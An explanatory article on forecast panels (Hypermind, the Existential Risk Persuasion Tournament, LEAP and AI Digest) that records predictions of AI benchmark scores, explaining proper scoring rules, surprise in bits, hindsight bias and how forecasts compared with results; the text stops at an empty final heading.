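# Forecast panels that record what people expect of AI benchmarks before the results are known

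## What makes an AI result surprising, and why the forecast must come first

Forecast panels ask people to predict how well AI systems will score on standard tests, and store the dated answers before anyone knows the results. Anyone can then compare the scores with what people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). AI Digest runs a yearly survey, and public platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold carry similar questions. Two one-off tournaments, held in 2021 and 2022, came before LEAP and the AI Digest surveys, and enough of their questions have been resolved to show how recorded forecasts are useful.

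### Benchmarks, forecasts and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The early forecasting record is mostly about two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MATH contains free-response problems from contests for strong high-school students. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, according to a 2023 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, while the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in 2021. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Guessing scores about 25%, and experts in each subject score about 90%. Forecasters usually have to predict the state of the art, which is the best score anyone has reported on a benchmark by a given date.

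A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 10% chance that an AI passes some exam by December. Because a score can fall anywhere on a scale, forecasters more often predict it with a quantile forecast, a list of values with the probability that the score will fall below each one. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (July 2022), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt forecast the state-of-the-art score on MATH at the end of June 2023. He gave a 10% chance of a score below 55%, a one-in-three chance of a score below 66%, even odds of a score above or below about 73% (the median), and a 10% chance of a score above 90%. The distance between the outer values shows how unsure the forecaster is.

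Forecasters who earn money or reputation from their answers might shade them, so organisers use proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is the standard example. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Puffing the answer up to 90% costs only 0.01 if the event happens but 0.81 if it doesn't, and the expected score gets worse, at 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects

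$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. No amount of cleverness about the reported number removes the remaining term, $p(1-p)$. It comes from the uncertainty of the event.

### Surprise, and three things people mistake for it

The surprise of an outcome is how improbable it was under a forecast that someone recorded beforehand. A convenient unit is the bit. If the forecast gave the outcome probability $p$, the surprise is

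$$s = \log_2(1/p).$$

An outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, as much as a fair coin landing heads. Probability one quarter gives 2 bits, one eighth gives 3, and each further bit is equivalent to one more head in a row. Surprise in bits is also a proper scoring rule, called the logarithmic score, and it distinguishes between small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 2% and another gave it 0.02%, their Brier scores are 0.96 and almost exactly 1, while their scores in bits are 5.6 and 12.3.

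When a result is a score on a scale, any exact value, such as 50.3%, has a tiny probability under any sensible forecast, so the usual measure of surprise is the probability the forecaster put on a result at least that extreme. Surprise depends on the forecast, and the same score can be routine for one person and astonishing for another.

A large jump in scores is not surprising if forecasters expected it, though people often treat it as if it were. Between June 2022 and June 2023, the state of the art on MATH rose from 50.3% to 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that this result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast Steinhardt had published, slightly below the median. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% within a year. The median forecast had been 40%, according to Epoch AI's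 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Percentage points are also a poor measure of progress. Todd (2026) explains in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a move from 2% to 4% is the same size as a move from 10% to 20%.

A missed median is even weaker evidence, because half of all outcomes will land above even a perfect forecaster's median. Steinhardt's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 82%, and the result, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was 86.4%. That was the 66th percentile of the forecast, so Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high, or roughly 1.6 bits of surprise. In July 2022, the paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind had a median of 72.5% for the same result, and their distribution was so narrow that 86.4% lay far outside the range they expected.

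Public excitement differs from surprise, though the two sometimes coincide. Journalists called ChatGPT "breathtaking" and "dazzling", and the essay on Planned Obsolescence properly checked that impression against forecasts people had registered beforehand. The impression mostly held up. But in 2025 and 2026 the common complaint was that AI was overhyped, while Todd found that superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), the general public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had all expected slower progress over the preceding 18 months than occurred. A benchmark on which scores barely move can also surprise forecasters who expected a large gain, without receiving any press coverage.

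### Why memory won't do

Forecasts need to be recorded before the result is known because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Asking people afterward whether they had expected the result would be much easier, but this bias would distort their answers. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports two forms of the effect in one experiment. People who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than they had given it earlier, and higher than other people gave it without knowing the outcome.

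In the classic memory test of hindsight bias, an experimenter asks how many muscles a person uses for talking, and a participant guesses, say, 30. Some time later the experimenter reveals the answer, 72, and asks for the original guess. Participants tend to recall a number closer to 72 than the one they gave. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* reports that this happens even when the experimenter tells people to ignore the correct answer. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Postdiction*, a review of how later information reshapes earlier impressions, reports that after President Nixon's visit to China, people overrated how well they had predicted the thaw between the two countries.

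*Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?* compares psychologists' two main accounts of how knowing an outcome changes people's memory of their predictions. In one, learning the outcome damages the memory of the original judgement or makes it harder to retrieve. In the other, people have no clear memory of it, so they start from the known outcome, adjust towards what they think they must have predicted, and stop too soon. Either way, the outcome biases the number they recall, and trying to be honest doesn't help much.

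Estimating the size of hindsight bias and subtracting it looks hopeless, because its parts can shift in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports an experiment in which participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it, the reverse of the usual pattern. Yet their memory of what they had expected shifted towards what happened. So someone can sincerely report having been stunned by an AI result and still misremember their forecast as closer to it than it was.

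Language models must also make their forecasts before the result is known, since the answer may otherwise be in their training text. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) therefore uses only questions about future events, whose answers are unknown when the model or person submits a forecast.

### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, these were adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can still label deliberately altered pictures correctly, and Something Something v2, a test of video understanding. Professional forecasters on Hypermind had until the end of September to enter full probability distributions. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, split across the four years with more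 money for the later ones, and Hypermind typically uses a proper scoring rule to set payouts.

*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. For June 2022, the forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the recorded distributions. Video understanding improved somewhat faster than predicted and robustness to altered images somewhat more slowly, but neither result was very surprising. The best-known miss is the one on MATH. The forecasters had predicted a score a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had found startlingly bold, and models reached that level three years earlier.

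But that number depends on the timing of one paper. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model that raised the record from about 7%, and Google published it on the day the question closed. Had the paper appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest's first year would have been remembered for overoptimism about mathematics. The MMLU result is less dramatic than the MATH result but probably better evidence, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5% in March 2022, three months before the deadline.

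Hypermind's entry form was another weakness, since on some questions it capped how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. One participant, Eli Lifland, wrote in notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???" In a comment on Steinhardt's post, Lifland gave a 40% chance that a freer form would have put the MMLU result inside Lifland's own 90% interval. The cap explains little of the MATH miss, since Lifland thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would still have been above the 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limits. In its forecast for 2026, 50.3% was around the 75th percentile, so the group gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score that high four years after Google had reached it. The progress was therefore surprising by more than one careful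 forecast, but an exact number of bits for the Hypermind miss would be unreliable, because the cap partly determined how much probability the tails could hold, and in the far tail a small difference in probability amounts to several bits.

Steinhardt believed that the median AI researcher in 2021 would have done even worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had publicly called the MATH forecasts aggressive when they came out, was more bullish than most colleagues (by students' accounts too), and had heard at least one person dismiss the MATH dataset as pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt acknowledged that none of this was a recorded forecast. A year later, some experts did register forecasts, and Steinhardt found that they did better than the generalists. Steinhardt attributed part of the difference to effort, since the earlier "forecasts" had come from informal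 hallway conversations. Later summaries tend to blur the distinction between recorded forecasts and informal impressions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Steinhardt's experiment found that AI experts and superforecasters alike had underestimated progress, with results in the far right tail of "their predicted distributions", but no such distributions exist for the experts of 2021.

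### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half domain experts, to answer 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate online groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups for another round of debate and revision, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

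By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute published an accuracy report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its AI results concern MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and the year an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the surprise in bits.

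| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. Since $\log_2(1/0.023) \approx 5.4$, it was about as surprising to them as five or six heads in a row. The experts gave it 8.6%, or about 1 in 12, and $\log_2(1/0.086) \approx 3.5$. The gap of 1.9 bits means that the experts had given the true outcome 3.7 times as much probability. Adding up the columns, which gives about 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts, would be valid only if the four outcomes were independent. They plainly weren't, since the same run of better language models pushed up at least three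 of them.

A single 5-bit event doesn't show that anyone forecast badly, because a few outcomes with a probability of 1 in 43 should occur among 172 questions. The evidence against both groups is that all four AI outcomes came in above expectations. On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

The Olympiad row deserves some extra suspicion. A question about when something will happen can settle early only if the event comes early, so the first batch of scored questions over-represents fast events. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that this selection distorts accuracy scores, and that leaving out forecasts on outcomes verified surprisingly early removes the distortion. Without the Olympiad, the averages for the three remaining benchmarks are about 12% for superforecasters and 30%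 for experts, which is a smaller underestimate but still an underestimate.

The same participants were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply skeptical of technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant, and individual forecasters did not beat either a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. So the gap between experts and superforecasters is specific to AI, and it is based on four related outcomes.

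Two tournaments are also too few to show that forecasters always underrate AI. A 2023 study of AI questions on Metaculus, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, cites an earlier analysis of 64 settled questions. That analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

### What a single round leaves out

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4 the following March. The Olympiad result came in July 2025, more than two and a half years after the last forecast. The 5.4 bits therefore measure how surprising that result was given what superforecasters believed in autumn 2022, without separating the effects of developments in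 between.

Surprise in bits splits up neatly over time, which makes the loss easy to see. Imagine a superforecaster who starts at 2.3%, moves to 20% after a year of strong models, stands at 60% on the eve of the contest, and then hears the news. (The middle two figures are invented.) The three steps cost

$$\log_2\frac{0.20}{0.023} + \log_2\frac{0.60}{0.20} + \log_2\frac{1}{0.60} \approx 3.1 + 1.6 + 0.7 = 5.4 \text{ bits}.$$

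On that path, most of the surprise came from earlier releases and little from the medal itself. Another forecaster might have stayed at 2.3% until the morning of the announcement and been surprised by all 5.4 bits at once. The record from 2022 is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which AI release changed people's minds, or whether anyone's mind had changed before the result.

The tournament gives some evidence of how people revise their forecasts, because participants forecast in more than one stage. In the initial stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Minerva's 50.3% came out at about that time, and by the final stage, around October, their forecasts were much higher, according to Steinhardt. The initial figures may partly reflect people running out of time. Still, these forecasts changed a lot after three months and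 one published result, while debate between the two camps changed few minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Running a new contest each year would fill the gap only if the same people answered. Hypermind collected new forecasts in 2022 for the following June, and they were wrong about MMLU again, but a commenter on Steinhardt's review asked whether some of them were entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. A crowd's median can move because its members changed their views or because different people answered. LEAP was built to separate these two causes by questioning a standing panel in repeated waves, so that each person's forecasts can be compared over time.

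## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute opened LEAP's first survey in June 2025. It plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years, and will start repeating some questions in the second year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the results of the first three waves. One large grant provides $1,071,000 over two years, a year less than the planned minimum (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

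### Who is on the panel

At launch the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For the experts, the institute wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult about AI, and it drew up lists in four fields:

- Computer scientists: the most-cited authors in AI, chosen separately within age groups, and the authors of top-rated papers at the leading machine learning conferences.
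- Economists: widely cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who attend conferences on the economics of AI.
- Industry staff: contributors to the most advanced AI models, and employees of the AI companies that have raised the most money.
- Policy researchers: five research staff picked at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

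The institute also invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. It asked invitees to suggest two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a simple guard against panelists recruiting only their allies.

Policy researchers are the largest group, with 119 members, followed by 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and ten are among the 200 most-cited authors in AI. Twenty of the industry staff work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The lists for the four fields held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people, or about 7%, had completed a survey by November 2025. Most of the other 59 experts presumably came through referrals and the *TIME* lists. The response rate was 11% among policy researchers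 and lowest, at 3.5%, among industry staff, the group closest to unreleased AI systems. The institute weights the answers to offset these differences.

Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is in geopolitics, and superforecasters underrated AI in the 2022 tournament despite their skill in that field. Members of the public came mostly from the institute's earlier studies on an online survey platform, where they had already put in several weeks of work, so they are more diligent than typical poll respondents.

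### What a panelist sees and gives

Each survey contains five or six questions. Each question gives background, a baseline (the current value, often with a chart of past values), and resolution criteria, which are the rules for determining the outcome. Panelists enter numerical forecasts and explain them in writing.

In Wave 1, one question asked for the highest score an AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Panelists were told that the problems are unpublished, take expert mathematicians hours or days, and are almost impossible to guess. The baseline was 19%, which OpenAI's o4-mini had reached by April 2025, and the final score would come from Epoch AI, which develops the benchmark. Panelists gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for each date and wrote a rationale. For 2031, the median expert forecast was 75% and the median public forecast was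 50%. About 23% of experts gave a 50th percentile of 90% or higher, which the institute counts as saturation.

For events that either happen or don't, panelists instead give a probability, as in the Wave 2 question on whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. For a few questions, the institute collects only a single best guess.

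The three-number format is quick to fill in, but it records little about the outcomes that would surprise people most. If a score lands above someone's 75th percentile, the surprise is at least 2 bits, but the forecast alone can't show whether it was 2 bits or 10. The institute estimates the rest of the distribution by fitting a smooth curve through the three points, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the result may be less reliable in the tails. The 2022 tournament recorded more of the upper tail because it collected 95th percentiles. LEAP has since collected a 90th percentile on at least one question. In Wave 10 the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would be at least 10% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. An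 outcome above a forecaster's 90th percentile is a surprise of at least about 3.3 bits.

Experts' written rationales averaged 92 words, and nearly half of the superforecasters' ran past 100. The rationales help show whether people answered the same question. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The question resolves to yes only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, reports a solution. If humans did part of the work, five mathematicians vote on whether the AI's help was substantial. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI was about what counts as substantial help. Panelists with high forecasts tended to think that any real speed-up of human work would count. Those with low forecasts tended to read the phrase strictly, and one of them pointed to the criteria, under which the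 AI's part must be something that "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

The institute corrected less than 1% of forecasts. It discards percentiles that are out of order, and it raised any FrontierMath forecast below 19% to 19%, because a best score can't go down. It also removed two experts and 35 members of the public who had rushed through the surveys and written almost nothing. It doesn't remove people for speed alone, because several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information. LEAP forecasts therefore leave out some of the people who already know about upcoming results.

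### Pay, prizes and scoring

An expert who completes all twelve surveys planned for a year earns $2,000, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much, $83.33 per survey, and members of the public get $8 per survey. In the first three waves, the median time per survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for the public. At those times, experts earn roughly $227 an hour and superforecasters $56. The clock stops when a panelist leaves the page, even to look something up, so the real times are probably longer and the real rates lower.

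The fee doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the institute adds prizes for accuracy, and it uses proper scoring rules to award them. Probabilities get the Brier score and single best guesses get the squared error. Quantile forecasts get a rule known as the S-score or pinball loss. Suppose a panelist reports $q$ as the value that the outcome $y$ has a probability $\tau$ of falling below. The penalty is

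$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

For a 25th percentile, $\tau$ is 0.25. A panelist who reports 30% loses 2.5 points if the score turns out to be 40%, and 7.5 points if it turns out to be 20%. Raising the reported value by one point adds 0.75 to the loss if the outcome falls below the value and reduces it by 0.25 if the outcome falls above. If the panelist thinks there is a one-in-four chance of an outcome below the value, the expected increase is 0.25 × 0.75 and the expected reduction is 0.75 × 0.25. These cancel, so the panelist gains nothing by reporting a value higher or lower than their true estimate.

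The S-score depends mostly on how far off the forecasts were, and it penalizes overconfidence much less than a measure of surprise in bits does. Suppose two panelists both have a median of 40%, but one has quartiles of 35% and 45% and the other has quartiles of 25% and 55%. If the result is 60%, the three penalties add up to 27.5 for the confident panelist and 22.5 for the cautious one. If both had normal distributions in mind, the confident panelist gave a result of at least 60% a probability of about 0.35%, and the cautious one gave it 18%, so their surprise was 8.2 and 2.4 bits. Ranking panelists by LEAP's accuracy scores could therefore produce quite a different order from ranking them by surprise.

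Murphy and colleagues point out that a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the payment rises in proportion to the score. If a few large prizes go to the top performers, panelists can improve their odds of winning by reporting more extreme forecasts than they believe. The institute had not published its full prize formula by November 2025, so it is hard to say how strong this temptation is. Forecasts for 2031 also can't be scored until then, and a prize that far away is probably a weak reason to think hard today. The fee and the habit of doing the work properly may well matter more.

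Panelists can also win prizes for the best written rationales. Wave 1 offered ten prizes of $200 each. Human and AI judges score the rationales together, using criteria that the institute keeps private so that panelists don't tailor their writing to them.

### What the questions are about

The institute sorts its questions into five types:

- Inputs are what goes into building and running AI, such as investment or electricity. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%.
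- Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and this is where benchmark scores belong.
- Adoption is how much people use AI. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030.
- Impacts are effects on society, such as changes in the number of white-collar jobs.
- Scenarios are bundles of outcomes that describe a whole path for the technology. LEAP's main set has three, for slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030.

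Only two of the 18 questions in LEAP's first three waves ask for benchmark scores. One is the FrontierMath question. The other, in Wave 3, asks how the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) and the best closed ones will score on FrontierMath, a software engineering test called SWE-bench Verified and a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. Later waves added a few more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a Wave 4 question on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. Wave 5 asked when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions about future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did, though Good Judgment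 sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the matter. Wave 8 included a question on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. At least five of the first ten waves therefore contained a benchmark question, usually just one. LEAP gives far more detail about each benchmark forecast than most sources do, but it has recorded few such forecasts.

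Many of the 2026 questions are also conditional. In Wave 9 the institute asked how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and how much if it is rapid. The median expert's answers for 2026 were $25 billion and $31 billion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The FBI will publish the actual figure long before 2030, but until then nobody can say which forecast to compare it with. Conditional questions are a good way to learn what people think AI will change, but about half of the answers can't be used to measure surprise because at most one condition can come true.

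### The waves up to July 2026

| Wave | Dates | Subject | Benchmark question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened June 2025 | AI progress in general | FrontierMath |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | AI in science and medicine | None |
| 3 | Complete by 10 November 2025 | Adoption and social impact | Open and closed models on several benchmarks |
| 4 | 20 November to 20 December 2025 | AI research and development | LiveCodeBench Pro |
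| 5 to 7 | Wave 5 results out 23 February 2026 | Security and geopolitics; economic effects; robotics | ForecastBench (Wave 5) |
| 8 | Results out 2 June 2026 | AI timelines | METR time horizon |
| 9 | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | Major risks | None |
| 10 | 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Benefits | None |

LEAP ran ten waves in about 13 months, somewhat fewer than one a month. Fewer people answered after the first wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

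A survey stays open for three or four weeks, and its closing date can determine whether panelists answer before or after relevant news. Wave 9 asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute decided that this didn't count, because the question was about initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. If it had counted, it would have carried at least 2 bits of surprise for the median expert. Had the survey stayed open for another week, late panelists would have known the news when they answered, and their forecasts would have been poor evidence of what they had expected.

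The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that Wave 8 was the first to repeat an earlier question. The question, from Wave 1, asks how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale that runs from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the rise of humans. The institute had told panelists in Wave 1 that it would never settle this question because the answer is too subjective. Comparing the two sets of answers can therefore show whether people changed their minds, but not who was right.

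### What earlier surveys lacked

Before LEAP, most surveys of AI experts went to authors at the leading AI conferences. The best-known series, by Katja Grace and colleagues, began with a paper in 2018 and asked researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP to reduce five weaknesses they identify in such surveys.

Conference authors are only one kind of expert, and those who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. LEAP draws on a wider list of experts, which also makes it possible to check whether economists and computer scientists expect different things. In the first three waves, the differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant. With a take-up of 7%, the experts who joined may still differ from those who didn't.

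Most of the earlier surveys were also snapshots. Grace's group and others later asked slightly modified versions of their questions and matched some respondents to their earlier answers, but they had no standing panel. LEAP's clearest advantage is that it has one, though this will help only if panelists stay for years and the institute repeats questions that can be resolved.

Vague questions let everyone claim to have been right. LEAP writes its criteria in advance and shows them to panelists, which helps a lot but doesn't always prevent misreadings. The institute dropped a Wave 3 question on AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. LEAP resolves some other questions by polling the panel itself, and titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread one of them.

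Short surveys with a flat fee give people little reason to think carefully or to report what they really believe. LEAP's fees, prizes and baselines are meant to address this. Its surveys also take about 44 minutes, several times the 10 to 15 that Pew Research Center aims for in its American polls. But if everyone starts from the same baseline, their errors are likely to be in the same direction, so averaging many forecasts removes less of the error.

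The hardest remaining weakness to fix is the time horizon. Earlier surveys often asked about 10, 20 or 50 years ahead, and nobody can check such forecasts in time to use them. LEAP mixes long-term questions with short-term ones that resolve from the end of 2025 onward, in the hope that people who do well on the short-term questions are worth listening to on the long-term ones. In the only close precedent, the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term beliefs, so knowing who had been right so far would not have told a policymaker whether to expect fast or slow progress later. This was one tournament with 38 resolved questions, so it doesn't show that accuracy is useless as a guide. Murphy and colleagues expect a more precise test as LEAP's questions for 2027 and 2030 resolve.

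## AI Digest's yearly forecasting surveys

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations run by the organisation Sage, asks people to forecast only to the end of the coming year. Its first survey therefore already has a full set of forecasts and outcomes, while most of LEAP's forecasts cannot be scored for years. AI Digest designed the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that later published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The questions reflect that concern, with about half covering benchmarks related to AI research and the rest covering AI's dangers, revenue and public standing.

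### How the 2025 survey worked

AI Digest's survey for 2025 was open to anyone from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The survey had eleven questions, all optional. Five asked for benchmark scores, and four asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are, each in a different risk category (OpenAI dropped one of these categories during the year). The last two asked about the revenue of three AI companies and the share of Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem. The number of answers fell from 380 on the first benchmark question to 317 on each of the last two questions.

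Each benchmark question came with background, the best AI score so far and usually a human score for comparison. Respondents gave a central estimate and could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The survey's headline forecast for each question is the median of the central estimates. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered a question gave a valid interval. For the rest, AI Digest has only a central estimate, which isn't enough to calculate surprise in bits. For example, someone who forecast 62% and then saw a score of 82% might have thought beforehand that 82% was quite likely or nearly impossible.

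Unlike LEAP, which pays fees and prizes, AI Digest rewarded accuracy only with a place on a public leaderboard of 413 forecasters. Some of the organisers competed too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three staff members who finished 10th, 16th and 41st. These ranks may not be representative, because the list covers only staff who chose to publish their names with their forecasts. Eli Lifland, who chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

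### Who answered

AI Digest promoted the survey on X, in its newsletter and through its staff's networks. A few well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, and some of their followers probably answered as a result. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less.

The survey also asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave 2030 or earlier, and 90% gave 2040 or earlier. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. This mix of views is not common outside the AI safety community, where Epoch AI describes it as fairly common. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, recalls forecasting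 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and being more bullish than most panelists. AI Digest's median respondent had expected 40% by the end of 2025.

### Benchmark results

Three of the five benchmarks are new here. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set the scale so that the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, though a better solution can score higher. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and computer science students completed 72.4% of them.

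The last column of the table shows the actual gain as a percentage of the gain the median respondent expected. A figure above 100% means progress was faster than the median forecast.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
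| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

The largest miss was on Cybench. The median respondent expected the best AI to fail 38% of the tasks, but it failed 18%. Epoch AI suggested two reasons, based on the few dozen written rationales. Many respondents stressed how hard the tasks were without extending the trend in past scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those would invite scrutiny. The starting score was also out of date. Epoch AI presents its explanation as a guess, and a few dozen rationales are weak evidence about the other 300 or so respondents.

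Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that the latest models, which reason at length before answering, were especially suited to coding tasks. Others argued that companies were training specifically for this benchmark, or that scores tend to climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the shortfall slightly puzzling. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, because separate analyses put their share at 5% to 10%. It may have been chance. But Epoch AI also reports that at least one of the many models it had run had solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast of 88% was therefore ambitious, because it required a single model to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

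Some respondents don't seem to have read the background closely. They forecast average RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which is about 1.82 based on the estimated maximum for each of the seven tasks.

### Revenue and public concern

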